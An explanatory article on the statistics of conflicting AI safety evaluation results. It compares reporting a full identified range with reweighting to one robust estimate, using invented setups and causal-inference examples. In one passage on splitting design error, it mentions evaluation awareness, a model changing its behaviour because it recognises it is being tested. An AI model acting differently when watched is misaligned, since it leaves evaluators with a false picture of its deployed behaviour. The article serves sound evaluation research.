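# Conflicting estimates of a safety intervention's effect: one robust figure or the full range

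## What it means for evaluations of a safety intervention to disagree

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to an AI system, or to how they deploy it, to reduce harmful behaviour. Examples include extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and a filter that blocks suspicious outputs. Evaluators estimate an intervention's effect by measuring the system's behaviour with and without it and taking the difference. To do this, they need an evaluation setup, which consists of tasks, an environment for the system to act in, prompts, a scoring method and a choice of which conditions to compare. Competent evaluators can build different setups and get different effects for the same intervention, and they cannot tell from the results which estimate is closer to the truth. Statisticians have long faced the same problem in studies where they cannot run an experiment,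 and most of the methods for dealing with it come from that work.

In an invented example, two teams test the same language model before and after safety training, one using setup A and the other setup B. In both setups, half the tasks are chat, where the model answers in text, and half are agentic, where it uses tools over many steps, for example to run commands or send messages. The outcome is the share of runs in which the model takes a harmful action. The effect is the change in that share, in percentage points, so a negative number means the training helped.

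| Setup | Chat tasks | Agentic tasks | All tasks | Standard error (all tasks) | 95% interval (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −4 | −8 | 0.3 | −8.6 to −7.4 |
| B | −14 | +2 | −6 | 0.6 | −7.2 to −4.8 |

Both totals favour the training, but their intervals do not overlap. The totals also hide a larger disagreement between the setups. On chat tasks B shows slightly more benefit than A, but on agentic tasks they are six points apart and differ in sign, with the training making the model more harmful under B. Such a reversal is plausible. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that a model trained to resist attacks can be less safe than the model it started from, and *ClawSafety* (2026) builds on the hypothesis that safety in chat does not fully carry over to agents.

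### Sampling error and design error

A standard error describes sampling error, which is how far an estimate tends to stray because the evaluator ran a finite number of tasks and the model's outputs vary from run to run. If the two teams' runs are independent, the 2-point gap between the totals has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.67. The gap is about three times that, so chance is a poor explanation for it. This calculation is a better check than whether the intervals overlap. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2026) points out that the uncertainty of a difference also depends on how the two estimates are correlated. If the correlation is strong, a small difference can be precise even when each interval is wide.

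If each team ran a hundred times as many tasks, the standard errors would fall to 0.03 and 0.06. If the estimates stayed the same, the intervals would become −8.06 to −7.94 and −6.12 to −5.88, and the disagreement would be as large as before. A design's estimand is the quantity it would yield with unlimited data. The target effect is the effect the developer wants to know, here the change in harmful actions in real use. A and B would have estimands near −8 and −6, so at least one of them would differ from the target effect. The difference between a design's estimand and the target effect is design error, which more data from the same design cannot remove.

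*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for trials that randomise people to AI access, makes a similar division. Statistical conclusion validity covers whether estimates are precise and stable. Internal validity covers whether AI access caused the difference within the study, and external validity covers whether the finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. A very precise study can still lack internal or external validity.

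Most statistical work on conflicting estimates concerns internal validity. In an observational study, where the researcher does not assign the treatment, the people who take a drug may differ from those who do not, and the analyst has to decide which of their characteristics to adjust for. An AI evaluator seldom has this problem, because the evaluator usually runs both versions of the model on the same tasks. The evaluator's uncertainty is about whether the effect measured in the test setup will be the same in deployment. This is the main difference between the two fields, and it matters whenever one borrows a method from the other.

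### Potential outcomes

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, drew on work by the statistician Donald Rubin to set out a now standard definition of an effect. Each unit of study has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if it receives the treatment and Y(0) if it does not. The effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

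Nobody can observe the same unit's outcome both with and without a treatment, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A pupil who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot spend the same year on the old one. Holland described two ways around the problem. The statistical one is to treat some units and not others and compare their average outcomes, which works well if treatment is assigned at random. The other is to compare the same unit at different times, assuming that its response doesn't depend on when it is tested (temporal stability) or on earlier tests (causal transience). People rely on these assumptions when they flick a light switch and conclude what it does.

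Running two versions of a model on one task is much like flicking the switch. The model's weights do not change between runs, and the evaluator can reset the environment. Outputs vary by chance, but the evaluator can average over repeated runs. These are still assumptions, as Holland cautioned. If the first version leaves files behind that the second version finds, the second assumption fails. With ordinary care, though, an evaluator can come close to seeing both potential outcomes for every task in the setup.

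After deploying a safety-trained model, a developer sees how it behaves with this month's users but not how the old model would have behaved with them.

### Confounders, ignorability and overlap

Suppose the developer does use deployment records. In another invented case, a company switches on a safety filter for only some customer accounts. Half the accounts are used for hazardous work, such as security testing. Without the filter, 10% of runs on those accounts include a harmful action, compared with 3% on ordinary accounts. The filter lowers each rate by 2 percentage points. Staff sensibly switch it on for 80% of the hazardous accounts and only 20% of the ordinary ones.

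The filtered accounts then have a harm rate of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6%, and the unfiltered ones have a rate of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4%. A plain comparison makes a filter that removes 2 points of harm look as though it adds 2.2. The type of work is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gives the size of the error as the difference between the two groups in Y(0), the outcome without treatment. Here the filtered accounts would have had a rate of 8.6% without the filter, so the error is 8.6 − 4.4 = 4.2 points, the distance from −2 to +2.2.

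Errors of this kind can be very large in real data. The textbook reanalyses a well-known job-training programme that was tested in a randomised experiment, where training raised earnings by about $1,794. When Ding instead compares the trainees with people from outside the experiment, the trainees earn $8,506 less. Matching each trainee to an outsider with a similar background and earnings history changes the estimate to a gain of $1,748.

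Holding covariates fixed in this way is called adjustment, and the covariates the analyst chooses are the adjustment set. For the filter, the analyst compares filtered with unfiltered accounts separately within hazardous and ordinary work, finds −2 in each, and averages over the mix of accounts. This estimate is correct if two conditions hold. The first, ignorability, is that the treatment T is independent of the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) within each level of the adjustment set X. The second, overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, or 0 < P(T = 1 | X) < 1. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) describes overlap as failing when certain covariate values all but determine the treatment. If staff had filtered every hazardous account, for example, the records would contain no unfiltered hazardous accounts for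 comparison.

An analyst can check overlap by counting, but can't check ignorability that way. Suppose the records for hazardous accounts show 8% harm with the filter and 10% without. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the filter reduces harm by 2 percentage points. But if staff chose better-run accounts for the filter, and those accounts would have had 8% harm anyway, the filter does nothing. Both explanations fit the records equally well because they differ only in how much harm the filtered accounts would have had without the filter, which nobody observed. More records of the same kind would not help. Ding therefore calls ignorability "fundamentally untestable without additional assumptions".

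Researchers sometimes find evidence against ignorability by bringing in outside knowledge. Studies of elderly people had linked influenza vaccination to a remarkably large fall in deaths and hospital admissions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* recounts how Jackson and colleagues looked at the months before the influenza season, when the vaccine should have had little effect, and found an even greater apparent benefit, probably because healthier people were getting vaccinated. This check works only for someone who accepts that the vaccine cannot protect people before the virus is circulating, and that the same hidden differences between people affect the results in both periods.

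### Why adjusting for everything is not safe

To avoid leaving out a confounder, many statisticians, including Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum, have recommended adjusting for everything recorded before treatment. Judea Pearl, who developed the use of causal diagrams, objected that adjusting for some of these variables creates bias.

These variables are colliders, which are common effects of two other variables. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, explain the mechanism with a lawn sprinkler on a timer. You can't infer the weather from whether the sprinkler has run. But if the grass is wet and the sky is clear, the sprinkler has probably run. Once you know the common effect, evidence against one cause becomes evidence for the other.

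A small change to the filter example shows the harm. Suppose the filter has no effect. Of 400 accounts, half have a cautious administrator and, independently, half do hazardous work, so there are 100 accounts of each combination. The records contain neither fact. The harm rate is 10% for accounts that do hazardous work and 2% for the others. Cautious administrators switch the filter on 90% of the time, and other administrators do so 10% of the time. The records show which accounts have had a security review. Cautious administrators always ask for one and hazardous work always triggers one, but the review itself has no effect on anything.

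Without adjustment, filtered and unfiltered accounts both have a 6% harm rate, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. Adjusting for review introduces an error. Of the 300 reviewed accounts, 190 have the filter, and 100 of those do hazardous work, for a harm rate of 6.2%. The other 110 have no filter, and 100 of them do hazardous work, for a rate of 9.3%. Most reviewed accounts without a filter have no cautious administrator, so hazardous work must be the reason for their review. Among accounts with no review, the harm rate is the same with and without the filter. Averaged over all 400 accounts, the adjusted estimate is that the filter reduces harm by 2.3 percentage points, when it actually has no effect. Statisticians call this M-bias, after the shape of the causal diagram. Overlap holds throughout, and an analyst could not detect the mistake from the records.

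The size of M-bias depends on the strength of the links in the diagram. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) gives a deliberately extreme example with two biased coin tosses, in which the treatment raises the probability of the outcome by 0.16 and adjusting for the collider cuts the estimate to 0.06. (The paper prints both figures with a minus sign, but its own probabilities make them positive.) Ding and Miratrix derived a general formula for linear models with standardised variables. When the treatment has no true effect, adjusting for the collider produces a bias of −abcd / (1 − (ab)²), where the letters are the strengths of the four links. A product of four fractions is small, so links of 0.2 each give a bias of about −0.002, and links of 0.3 give about −0.008. If the two hidden causes are correlated, leaving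 the collider out also biases the estimate, often by more. With the relevant links and that correlation all at 0.2, the unadjusted error is 1.4 times the adjusted one.

So when in doubt, adjusting is usually the better choice, at least in the social and medical settings that Ding and Miratrix had in mind. It can still be the wrong choice, because strong links produce large biases. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) covers the case of a variable that is both a confounder and a collider, where neither adjusting nor leaving it alone gives the right answer.

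An analyst with two candidate adjustment sets therefore cannot safely default to either their union or their intersection. Suppose one set contains only X₁ and the other contains X₁ and X₂. If X₂ is a confounder, the union is right and the intersection is wrong. If X₂ is a collider of the kind just described, the reverse is true. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Which Covariates to Adjust for?*, simulated one case of each kind, and in each the 95% intervals from the wrong set never contained the true effect. They also give a real example from research on digital media and adolescent well-being, where it is unclear whether school grades and enjoyment of school come before media use or after it. Different answers lead to different adjustment sets, and one reanalysis of more than 355,000 adolescents produced estimates ranging from harmful to near zero, depending on this and other analytic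 choices.

### Splitting a setup's error in two

Evaluation setups go wrong in other ways, and a general account of design error has to cover both fields. García Meixide and Ríos Insua supply one. They separate the effect that an analysis would identify if its assumptions held from the effect that the investigator finally cares about. Calling the first of these the intended effect,

estimand − target effect = (estimand − intended effect) + (intended effect − target effect).

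The first bracket, the identification discrepancy, is the difference between what the design actually measures and the causal effect it was built to measure. The second, the target difference, is the difference between that causal effect and the effect relevant to the decision. A design is valid for the target effect when the two add up to zero.

Estimates from competing adjustment sets normally target the same average treatment effect in the same population, as long as the analyst does not trim the data differently for each set. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of them fails to identify that effect because its adjustment set omits a confounder or includes a collider.

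Both bracketed terms can be nonzero for A and B. Suppose the deployment effect is −5, and A's scorer looks only at the model's first reply, so it misses runs in which the trained model refuses politely and then carries out the request anyway. If such runs are 1.5% of the total, and the untrained model never behaves this way, the training's effect on A's own tasks is −6.5, but A reports −8. The identification discrepancy is −1.5. The other −1.5 of A's difference from the deployment effect is target difference, because even a perfect scorer would have measured the effect on A's tasks and not on what users ask for. B might score every run correctly, have no identification discrepancy, and still be a point away from −5.

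The mix of tasks alone can produce a large target difference. If every figure in A's row of the table is correct for its type of task and nine-tenths of deployment is agentic, the target effect is 0.1 × (−12) + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.8. A's total of −8 is then wrong by 3.2 points, even with no mistake in the setup. The same calculation with B's figures gives +0.4, which would make the training slightly harmful instead of beneficial.

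Other differences in what evaluations estimate are harder to see. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, studied what happens when a reviewer checks an AI agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. They define three effects of this intervention: checking a given action while later checks happen at random, checking it with no later checks, and following a rule for when to check throughout the task, compared with never checking. These effects can differ because a check changes what the agent does next, and therefore which later actions there are to check. Sawarni and colleagues argue that results on a benchmark, which fixes its tasks, environment and scoring in advance, do not show what such interventions are worth in deployment.

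It is not always obvious which bracket an error belongs in. For example, a model may change its behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. If the evaluator set out to measure how training changes behaviour under test conditions, this awareness is part of the intended effect, and any error it causes is target difference. If the evaluator meant to measure behaviour when the model believes the situation is real, the same awareness is an identification discrepancy. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, a paper on combining studies, addresses the same difficulty using the terms internal and external bias. Its remedy is to write a short protocol for an idealised version of each study, free of internal bias, and to measure both kinds of error against it. An evaluator can do the same by stating, before running anything, which model behaviour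 on which tasks the setup should capture.

The split explains where an error can come from, but the results alone are not enough to calculate it. They show only that the errors of A and B differ by 2 points. If the deployment effect is −8, A is right and B is off by +2. If it is −6, B is right and A is off by −2. If the training has no effect in deployment, the errors are −8 and −6, which fits the results equally well.

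A developer with these two reports has to tell someone, perhaps a regulator or a colleague deciding on a release, how well the safety training works. The developer could report −8, −6, the range between them with a margin for sampling error, or another figure with its assumptions stated. Statisticians have detailed answers about what to report when adjustment sets compete, where each analysis is meant to estimate the same effect and the doubt is about confounding. It is an open question whether those answers also apply to evaluation setups, where confounding is mostly absent and each setup may measure a different effect.

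## The case for reporting the full range

A cautious developer with two conflicting reports would publish every value of the effect that the evidence leaves open. This approach draws on the economic theory of partial identification, which Charles Manski of Northwestern University has worked on since the late 1980s. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski summarizes empirical reasoning as "assumptions + data → conclusions". When the data and assumptions leave more than one value possible, those values make up the identified set. Manski advises reporting the whole set, even if it is uncomfortably large.

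### Partial identification

Missing outcomes are the simplest case. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times and the automatic scorer crashes on 100 of the runs. Of the 900 scored runs, 45 are harmful. The overall rate of harmful runs is 4.5% if none of the other 100 are harmful and 14.5% if all of them are. With no assumption about the crashed runs, that range is the identified set. Its width equals the share of runs without a score, so increasing the number of runs to 100,000 would not narrow it if the scorer still crashed on a tenth of them.

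If an evaluator assumes that the crashed runs are at least as harmful as the others, the lower end of the range rises to 5%. Assuming that they are exactly as harmful reduces the range to a single figure, 5%. The second assumption is convenient but doubtful, since a scorer might well crash on long, messy runs in which harm is more common. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less believable, a trade-off that Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

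*Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact figures that rest on assumptions few people would accept. Of the forms it describes, the closest to the case of setups A and B is "dueling certitudes", in which two analysts give exact answers that contradict each other. In the 1990s, for example, the RAND Corporation estimated that cutting US cocaine consumption by 1% through action in the countries that produce it would cost $783 million. The Institute for Defense Analyses, starting from different assumptions, put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars a year. An official who favoured drug treatment cited the first study in Congress, and a subcommittee chairman who favoured interdiction cited the second.

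Manski prefers what he calls layered reporting, which starts with weak assumptions and adds stronger ones step by step. He and the criminologist Daniel Nagin used it to study whether young offenders in Utah were more likely to reoffend after confinement or after treatment outside an institution. Without assumptions about how judges chose sentences, the two could draw only weak conclusions from the records. If judges chose whichever sentence would minimise reoffending, the data suggested that confining everyone would lead to more reoffending than confining no one, but the data suggested the opposite if judges confined only the offenders they thought riskier. The three results together show that the answer depends on what is assumed about judges. In an acceptance speech for a Frontiers of Knowledge award, Manski (2026) added that false certainty hides the value of further research by making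 it seem that there is nothing left to find out.

### The union and the convex hull

For A and B, a fairly weak starting point is the at-least-one-valid assumption: one or more of the designs are valid, but nobody knows which. Write θ for the target effect and I₁, …, I_J for the designs' 95% confidence intervals. Then:

1. If design k is valid, P(θ ∈ I_k) ≥ 0.95.
2. The union I₁ ∪ … ∪ I_J contains I_k, so P(θ ∈ I₁ ∪ … ∪ I_J) ≥ 0.95.

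The argument works whichever design k is, so the analyst does not have to identify it. García Meixide and Ríos Insua require the analyst to fix the list of designs without regard to the results, and each interval to have its stated coverage when its design is valid.

The union of the intervals for A and B has two pieces, −8.6 to −7.4 and −7.2 to −4.8. The convex hull is the single interval from the lowest end to the highest, −8.6 to −4.8. It contains the union, so its coverage is at least as high. For now, the hull adds only the gap between −7.4 and −7.2. If each team ran a hundred times as many tasks and the estimates stayed the same, the union would shrink to two narrow intervals around −8 and −6 with a combined width of about 0.36 points, while the hull would still be 2.18 points wide.

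If A or B is valid, the effect is near −8 or near −6 and cannot be −7, so a careful report under this assumption gives both pieces. The hull is easier to print, but most of that remaining width consists of values the assumption excludes. The hull makes more sense for someone who suspects that both setups are somewhat wrong and that the truth lies between them, but that is a different assumption and would have to be defended separately.

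In the two simulations that Ghosh and Rothenhäusler ran with competing adjustment sets, the hull contained the true effect 98.0% and 96.7% of the time, while the interval from the wrong adjustment set never did. But the hull was wider than the interval from the correct set, averaging 2.85 units compared with 0.39 in the first simulation and 3.09 compared with 1.12 in the second.

### What a single number costs

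Could a well-chosen single figure do as well as the range? Ghosh and Rothenhäusler prove a limit on how good any such figure can be. Let L and U be the lowest and highest estimands among the candidate designs, and let a be any number the analyst reports. The distances from a to L and from a to U add up to at least U − L, so the larger of them is at least half of that:

max(|a − L|, |a − U|) ≥ (U − L)/2.

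Squaring gives a worst-case squared error of at least (U − L)²/4 (their Lemma 4.2). Only the midpoint achieves this minimum.

The proof also requires the data to be compatible with both L and U. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler show this for adjustment sets. For any candidate set, they fill in each treated person's missing untreated outcome with a random draw from untreated people who have the same values of the covariates in that set, and they do the reverse for each untreated person. The completed population matches all the original records, and ignorability holds in it for the chosen set. Since this works for every candidate set, the records cannot rule any of them out. A and B need no such construction, because test results alone do not restrict what happens in deployment.

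With estimands of −8 and −6, reporting −7 gives the smallest possible worst-case error, 1 point, while reporting either −8 or −6 risks an error of 2 points. But if at least one design is valid, −7 is certainly wrong, because it is neither design's estimand.

The lemma is about the worst case. A developer with good reason to give A a 90% chance of being right would do better on average with a figure close to −8, but the two reports do not establish that probability. The lemma also assumes a fixed population, so it does not apply to Ghosh and Rothenhäusler's approach, which moves to a population on which the designs agree.

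### Assumptions that narrow the range

An evaluator may be able to defend other assumptions that fall between "one of these is exactly right" and "this one is right." García Meixide and Ríos Insua give rules for cases where the analyst can put limits on the size or direction of each design's bias. They state these rules for designs that share a target, but the same arithmetic applies to evaluation setups if "bias" means the whole difference between a setup's estimand and the effect in deployment.

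Suppose the evaluators can argue, from hand-checked runs and their knowledge of users, that A's bias is at most 1.5 points in either direction and B's is at most 1. With unlimited data, A's estimate implies an effect between −9.5 and −6.5, and B's implies one between −7 and −5. If both limits are right, the effect must lie in both intervals, so it is between −7 and −6.5. If only one limit is right and nobody knows which, the evaluators have to report the union, −9.5 to −5. If the limits were instead 0.5 points each, the intervals would be −8.5 to −7.5 and −6.5 to −5.5, which don't overlap, so at least one limit would have to be wrong.

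| What the evaluators assume | Range with unlimited data | Range with present data |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is valid | −8 or −6 | −8.6 to −7.4, or −7.2 to −4.8 |
| Both bias limits hold | −7 to −6.5 | −8.3 to −5.8 |
| One bias limit holds, unknown which | −9.5 to −5 | −10.1 to −3.8 |
| A overstates the benefit and B understates it | −8 to −6 | −8.6 to −4.8 |

For these data, the evaluators widen each design's confidence interval by its bias limit before combining them. When both limits must hold, both intervals must also contain the true effect, so the evaluators start from 97.5% intervals in the second row to keep the overall coverage at 95% or more.

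The narrowest of several intervals may have no effect on their intersection. Manski gives an example with three doctors whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The first doctor's interval is the narrowest, but the third sets the lower end of that range and the second sets the upper end.

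The last row of the table needs only the direction of each bias, which is often easier to argue for than its size. A's scorer might exaggerate the benefit of training by reading only the model's first reply, missing runs in which the trained model refuses and then carries out the request. B's scorer might randomly mislabel a fixed share of harmful and harmless runs, whichever model produced them, which would pull the measured difference towards zero and understate the benefit. If these are the only important errors, the deployment effect lies between −8 and −6, and the hull of the two confidence intervals covers it at least 95% of the time even though neither setup is valid. The evaluators would also have to rule out a large mismatch between test tasks and real use, which could reverse the direction of either bias.

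Statisticians have proved a relation of this kind for two common ways of evaluating a policy from before-and-after data. One compares the change in the treated group with the change in an untreated group, and the other adjusts for each group's starting level. García Meixide and Ríos Insua cite a result by Peng Ding and Fan Li that, under stated conditions, each method errs in a known direction when the other's assumption is correct, so the two estimates bracket the effect.

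### Extreme bounds

An analyst with a dozen possible covariates faces thousands of adjustment sets. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, proposed a way to report on all of them at once. Economists then commonly fitted many regressions and published the one they liked. Leamer asked them to divide the covariates into important ones, which stay in every regression, and doubtful ones, which may enter in any weighted combination or not at all. The analyst then finds the extreme bounds, the lowest and highest estimates that any of these regressions can produce. A conclusion that changes within the bounds is fragile. "The mapping is the message", Leamer wrote, meaning that a researcher's job is to report how assumptions lead to conclusions.

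Leamer's main example used 1950 figures from 44 US states to test whether the death penalty deters murder. A regression with all the covariates suggested that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. Leamer then computed the bounds for five imaginary researchers with different views of crime. Negative numbers are murders prevented per execution.

| Leamer's researcher | Covariates treated as doubtful | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
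|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Economic and social | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Social | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | All but the probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Punishment and social | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Punishment | −17.32 | 4.10 |

Two of the five would conclude that executions deter murder whichever regression they ran. The other three could find that executions cause murders. Leamer decided that any conclusion about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe.

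Extreme bounds are the ends of a set of point estimates, so unlike confidence intervals they include no margin for sampling error. Either end may come from an odd mixture of covariates that nobody would defend as a design. In *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, McAleer and Pagan proved that the bounds depend in a simple way on the F-statistic for dropping covariates, a standard measure of how much worse a regression fits without them, and concluded that the method adds nothing to traditional ones. They also argued that it is as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. Leamer's own table supports the charge of arbitrariness, because the answer depends heavily on which covariates the researcher calls doubtful. Still, a researcher who uses the method has to publish that choice, unlike one who quietly picks a favourite regression.

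### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists use a more descriptive method, multiverse analysis, to show how results depend on analytical choices. Researchers list the defensible options at each step, such as which covariates to adjust for and how to measure the outcome, then run the combinations and report all the results. A specification curve plots the results from lowest to highest and marks which options produced each one.

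*Improving Transparency* is a thesis version of the adolescent reanalysis mentioned earlier, which Orben did with Andrew Przybylski. It used specification curves on three large datasets and found a negative association that explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.06. Orben concluded that effects of this size are probably too small to justify a change in policy.

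Unlike the ends of an identified set, the ends of a specification curve need not enclose the true effect, because the curve is drawn without assuming that any specification is valid. The curve can also mix answers to different questions, since changing the definition of technology use or well-being changes the question, while changing the adjustment set does not.

The curve shows what share of specifications give each estimate. That share depends on how many variants somebody chose to run, so the curve is not a probability distribution, and a majority of specifications near −8 doesn't mean the effect is probably near −8. Suppose evaluators add nine variants of setup A that differ only in the wording of the prompts, and all nine give about −8. Ten of the eleven estimates are now near −8, but A's approach is no more likely to be valid than before. As García Meixide and Ríos Insua put it, "a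 hand-built catalog is not a random sample". A range is less affected by this problem because near-copies of a design barely move its ends.

Averaging the specifications has the same problem. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler object that the averaging in the adolescent study confuses disagreement between analyses with the absence of an effect. On agentic tasks, A gives −4 and B gives +2. Their average, −1, suggests that the training has little effect, although A shows a considerable benefit and B shows harm.

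Averages can also look more accurate than they are. Manski discusses climate research, where several dozen groups run their own models and analysts usually merge the projections into one. They do this partly because the average has tended to fit past climate better than the individual models do on average, a result that can follow from algebra alone. The estimates −8 and −6, for example, average −7. If the true effect is −8, the squared errors of the two estimates are 0 and 4, with a mean of 2, and the squared error of their average is 1. If the true effect is 0, the squared errors are 64 and 36, with a mean of 50, and the average's is 49. The average's squared error is below the mean in both cases, even though both estimates are badly wrong in the second.

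### Objections to the range

Critics of the range object that it does not shrink to a single figure as data accumulate. However many tasks the two teams run, the hull for A and B stays about 2 points wide if the estimates hold. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler regard this as a serious defect, because it leaves the ambiguity in place for a reader who wanted it resolved. Leamer would answer that the ambiguity is real. He adds the variance due to design error, which he calls misspecification uncertainty, to the sampling variance. If A's design error has a standard deviation of 1 point, A's total uncertainty is √(0.3² + 1²), or 1.04 points. A hundred times as many runs would reduce it only to 1.00. Leamer compares this to measuring a coin's width by adding more rooms full of volunteers with rulers when one needs a micrometer. If the range stays wide as runs accumulate, the developer at least has a reason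 to pay for a better kind of evaluation instead of more runs.

A single poor design can do more damage. Suppose a third team tests the model with a small, badly built setup C and finds that training increases harm by 3 points, with a standard error of 2. Its interval is −0.9 to 6.9, and the hull of all three intervals runs from −8.6 to 6.9. The developer can no longer say whether the training helps. Even if C were valid, its imprecision would have widened the range.

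The law of decreasing credibility also applies to the list of designs. Adding C makes it more believable that at least one design is valid, but weakens the conclusion. The theory has no rule for where to stop adding designs, so someone has to decide. If the developer excludes C after seeing that its result is inconvenient, the 95% guarantee no longer applies, so minimum standards for a setup, such as a tested scorer and a certain number of runs, have to be set before the results arrive.

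The most serious weakness is that the range covers only the designs that someone thought to include. Suppose the deployment effect is −5. The present hull, −8.6 to −4.8, contains it only because B's estimate is imprecise. With a hundred times as many runs, the hull would narrow to −8.06 to −5.88 and exclude the true effect. An error common to both setups could put the true effect outside the range in this way. In the cocaine dispute, a National Research Council committee chaired by Manski found neither study a credible basis for policy, so an interval from one estimate to the other would not have been guaranteed to contain the truth either. Manski also quotes a warning in a US health department forecast that actual costs might fall outside the range of all the forecasters' estimates.

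Leamer calls this the horizon problem and accepts that there is no formal way to know what lies beyond the designs on the list. He advises asking, before looking at the data, what you would do if the estimate had the wrong sign. If a particular omitted variable comes to mind, it belongs in the analysis from the start. An evaluator can likewise ask how they would explain a result showing that safety training increased harm. If they would blame unrealistic tasks or something the scorer missed, a setup without that fault should be on the list before testing begins.

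## The case for one estimate on a population where the designs agree

The range for A and B stays about 2 points wide however many tasks the two teams run. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler avoid this problem by looking for a way to reweight the population, counting some kinds of case more and others less, so that all the candidate designs have the same estimand. If at least one design is valid, that common figure is the true effect in the reweighted population, and its confidence interval shrinks as data accumulate. They first posted the method in May 2025 as assumption-robust inference and renamed it specification-robust inference in their October 2026 revision. They designed it for competing adjustment sets, but the numbers for A and B can illustrate it.

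### Reweighting A and B by hand

Half of each team's tasks were chat and half were agentic. Suppose instead that a share p of the tasks were chat. Going by each setup's results for the two kinds of task, the overall effects would be:

- Setup A: −12p − 4(1 − p) = −4 − 8p
- Setup B: −14p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 16p

The two effects are equal when 8p = 6, so p = 0.75, and both are then −10. To produce this mix, the evaluators weight each chat task by 1.5 and each agentic task by 0.5.

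The agreed figure of −10 lies outside the original range of −8 to −6, so it is not a compromise between the two estimates. Both setups show the training working better on chat tasks, and the new mix has more of those, so both totals move in the same direction. The setups also agree partly because the new mix gives less weight to agentic tasks, where they disagree most, with A showing a benefit and B showing harm.

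The true effect in the new mix is −10 only if A or B is right about each kind of task, not just the total. If the true effects were −10 on chat and −6 on agentic tasks, A's total of −8 would be correct by luck, but the true effect with 75% chat would be −9. An estimate that uses a valid adjustment set doesn't have this problem, because ignorability makes it right within every group of cases.

The −10 also has more sampling error than either original total, because the evaluators must estimate the 75% as well as the effects. If B's chat result had been −13 instead of −14, the setups would have agreed at 86% chat and an effect of −10.9. If each setup's results are equally precise for both kinds of task, the standard error of the −10 is about 0.95, compared with 0.3 for A's total and 0.6 for B's. The 95% interval is then −11.9 to −8.1, almost as wide as the hull of the original intervals. With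 a hundred times as many runs and the same results, the interval would be much narrower than the hull, at about 0.37 points compared with 2.18.

### Choosing the closest population

Only one mix of two kinds of task makes A and B agree, but with three kinds, many mixes do. Suppose half the chat tasks are short, with effects of −12 under A and −15 under B, and half are long, with effects of −12 and −13. The original totals are still −8 and −6. A and B now agree on a mix of two-thirds short chats and one-third agentic tasks, where the effect is −9.3, and on a mix of six-sevenths long chats and one-seventh agentic tasks, where it is −10.9.

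Ghosh and Rothenhäusler choose the population closest to the original one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here that population is 42% short chats, 32% long chats and 26% agentic tasks, with an effect of −9.9. Other common measures would pick nearly the same population when the change is small, but the reported effect can depend on the choice of measure when the change is large.

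To state the problem in general, let S₁, …, S_K be the candidate adjustment sets and let X∩ be the covariates that appear in all of them. For each set, define the contrast

τₖ = E[Y | T = 1, X in Sₖ] − E[Y | T = 0, X in Sₖ],

the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated cases with the same values of that set's covariates. If the set is valid, this is the causal effect for those cases. The analyst looks for a weight w, which depends only on X∩, is never negative and averages 1, that solves

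minimise E[w log w] subject to E[wτ₁] = E[wτ₂] = … = E[wτ_K].

The quantity E[w log w] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reweighted population from the original. It is zero if every weight is 1.

The solution has a simple form called an exponential tilt. Let gₖ be the average of τ₁ − τₖ among cases with the same shared covariates, and let g be the list of these differences for sets 2 to K. Then

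w(X∩) = exp(λ·g(X∩)) / E[exp(λ·g(X∩))],

where λ is the list of K − 1 numbers that minimises E[exp(λ·g)]. At the minimum, the derivative E[g exp(λ·g)] is zero, which means that the weighted differences between the sets average zero, as the constraint requires. For A and B, g is 2 on chat tasks and −6 on agentic ones, so the analyst minimises ½e^(2λ) + ½e^(−6λ). The answer is λ = (ln 3)/8, about 0.137, and it gives the weights of 1.5 and 0.5 found above.

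Ghosh, in *Specification-robust Causal Inference*, a set of slides on the method, lays out the computation, which goes as follows with real data:

1. Estimate each set's contrast with any standard method, such as a random forest.
2. Subtract each set's contrast from the first set's and regress the differences on the shared covariates, which gives an estimate of g.
3. Find the λ that minimises the sample average of exp(λ·g), a routine computation however many covariates there are.
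4. Compute each case's weight from the tilt formula.
5. Use the weights to average each set's estimated effects. For this step, the analyst corrects each predicted effect using the gap between the case's actual and predicted outcomes, divided by the estimated probability of the treatment status it had.
6. Combine the K results, with coefficients that add up to 1, and add a term that corrects for error in the estimated weights.

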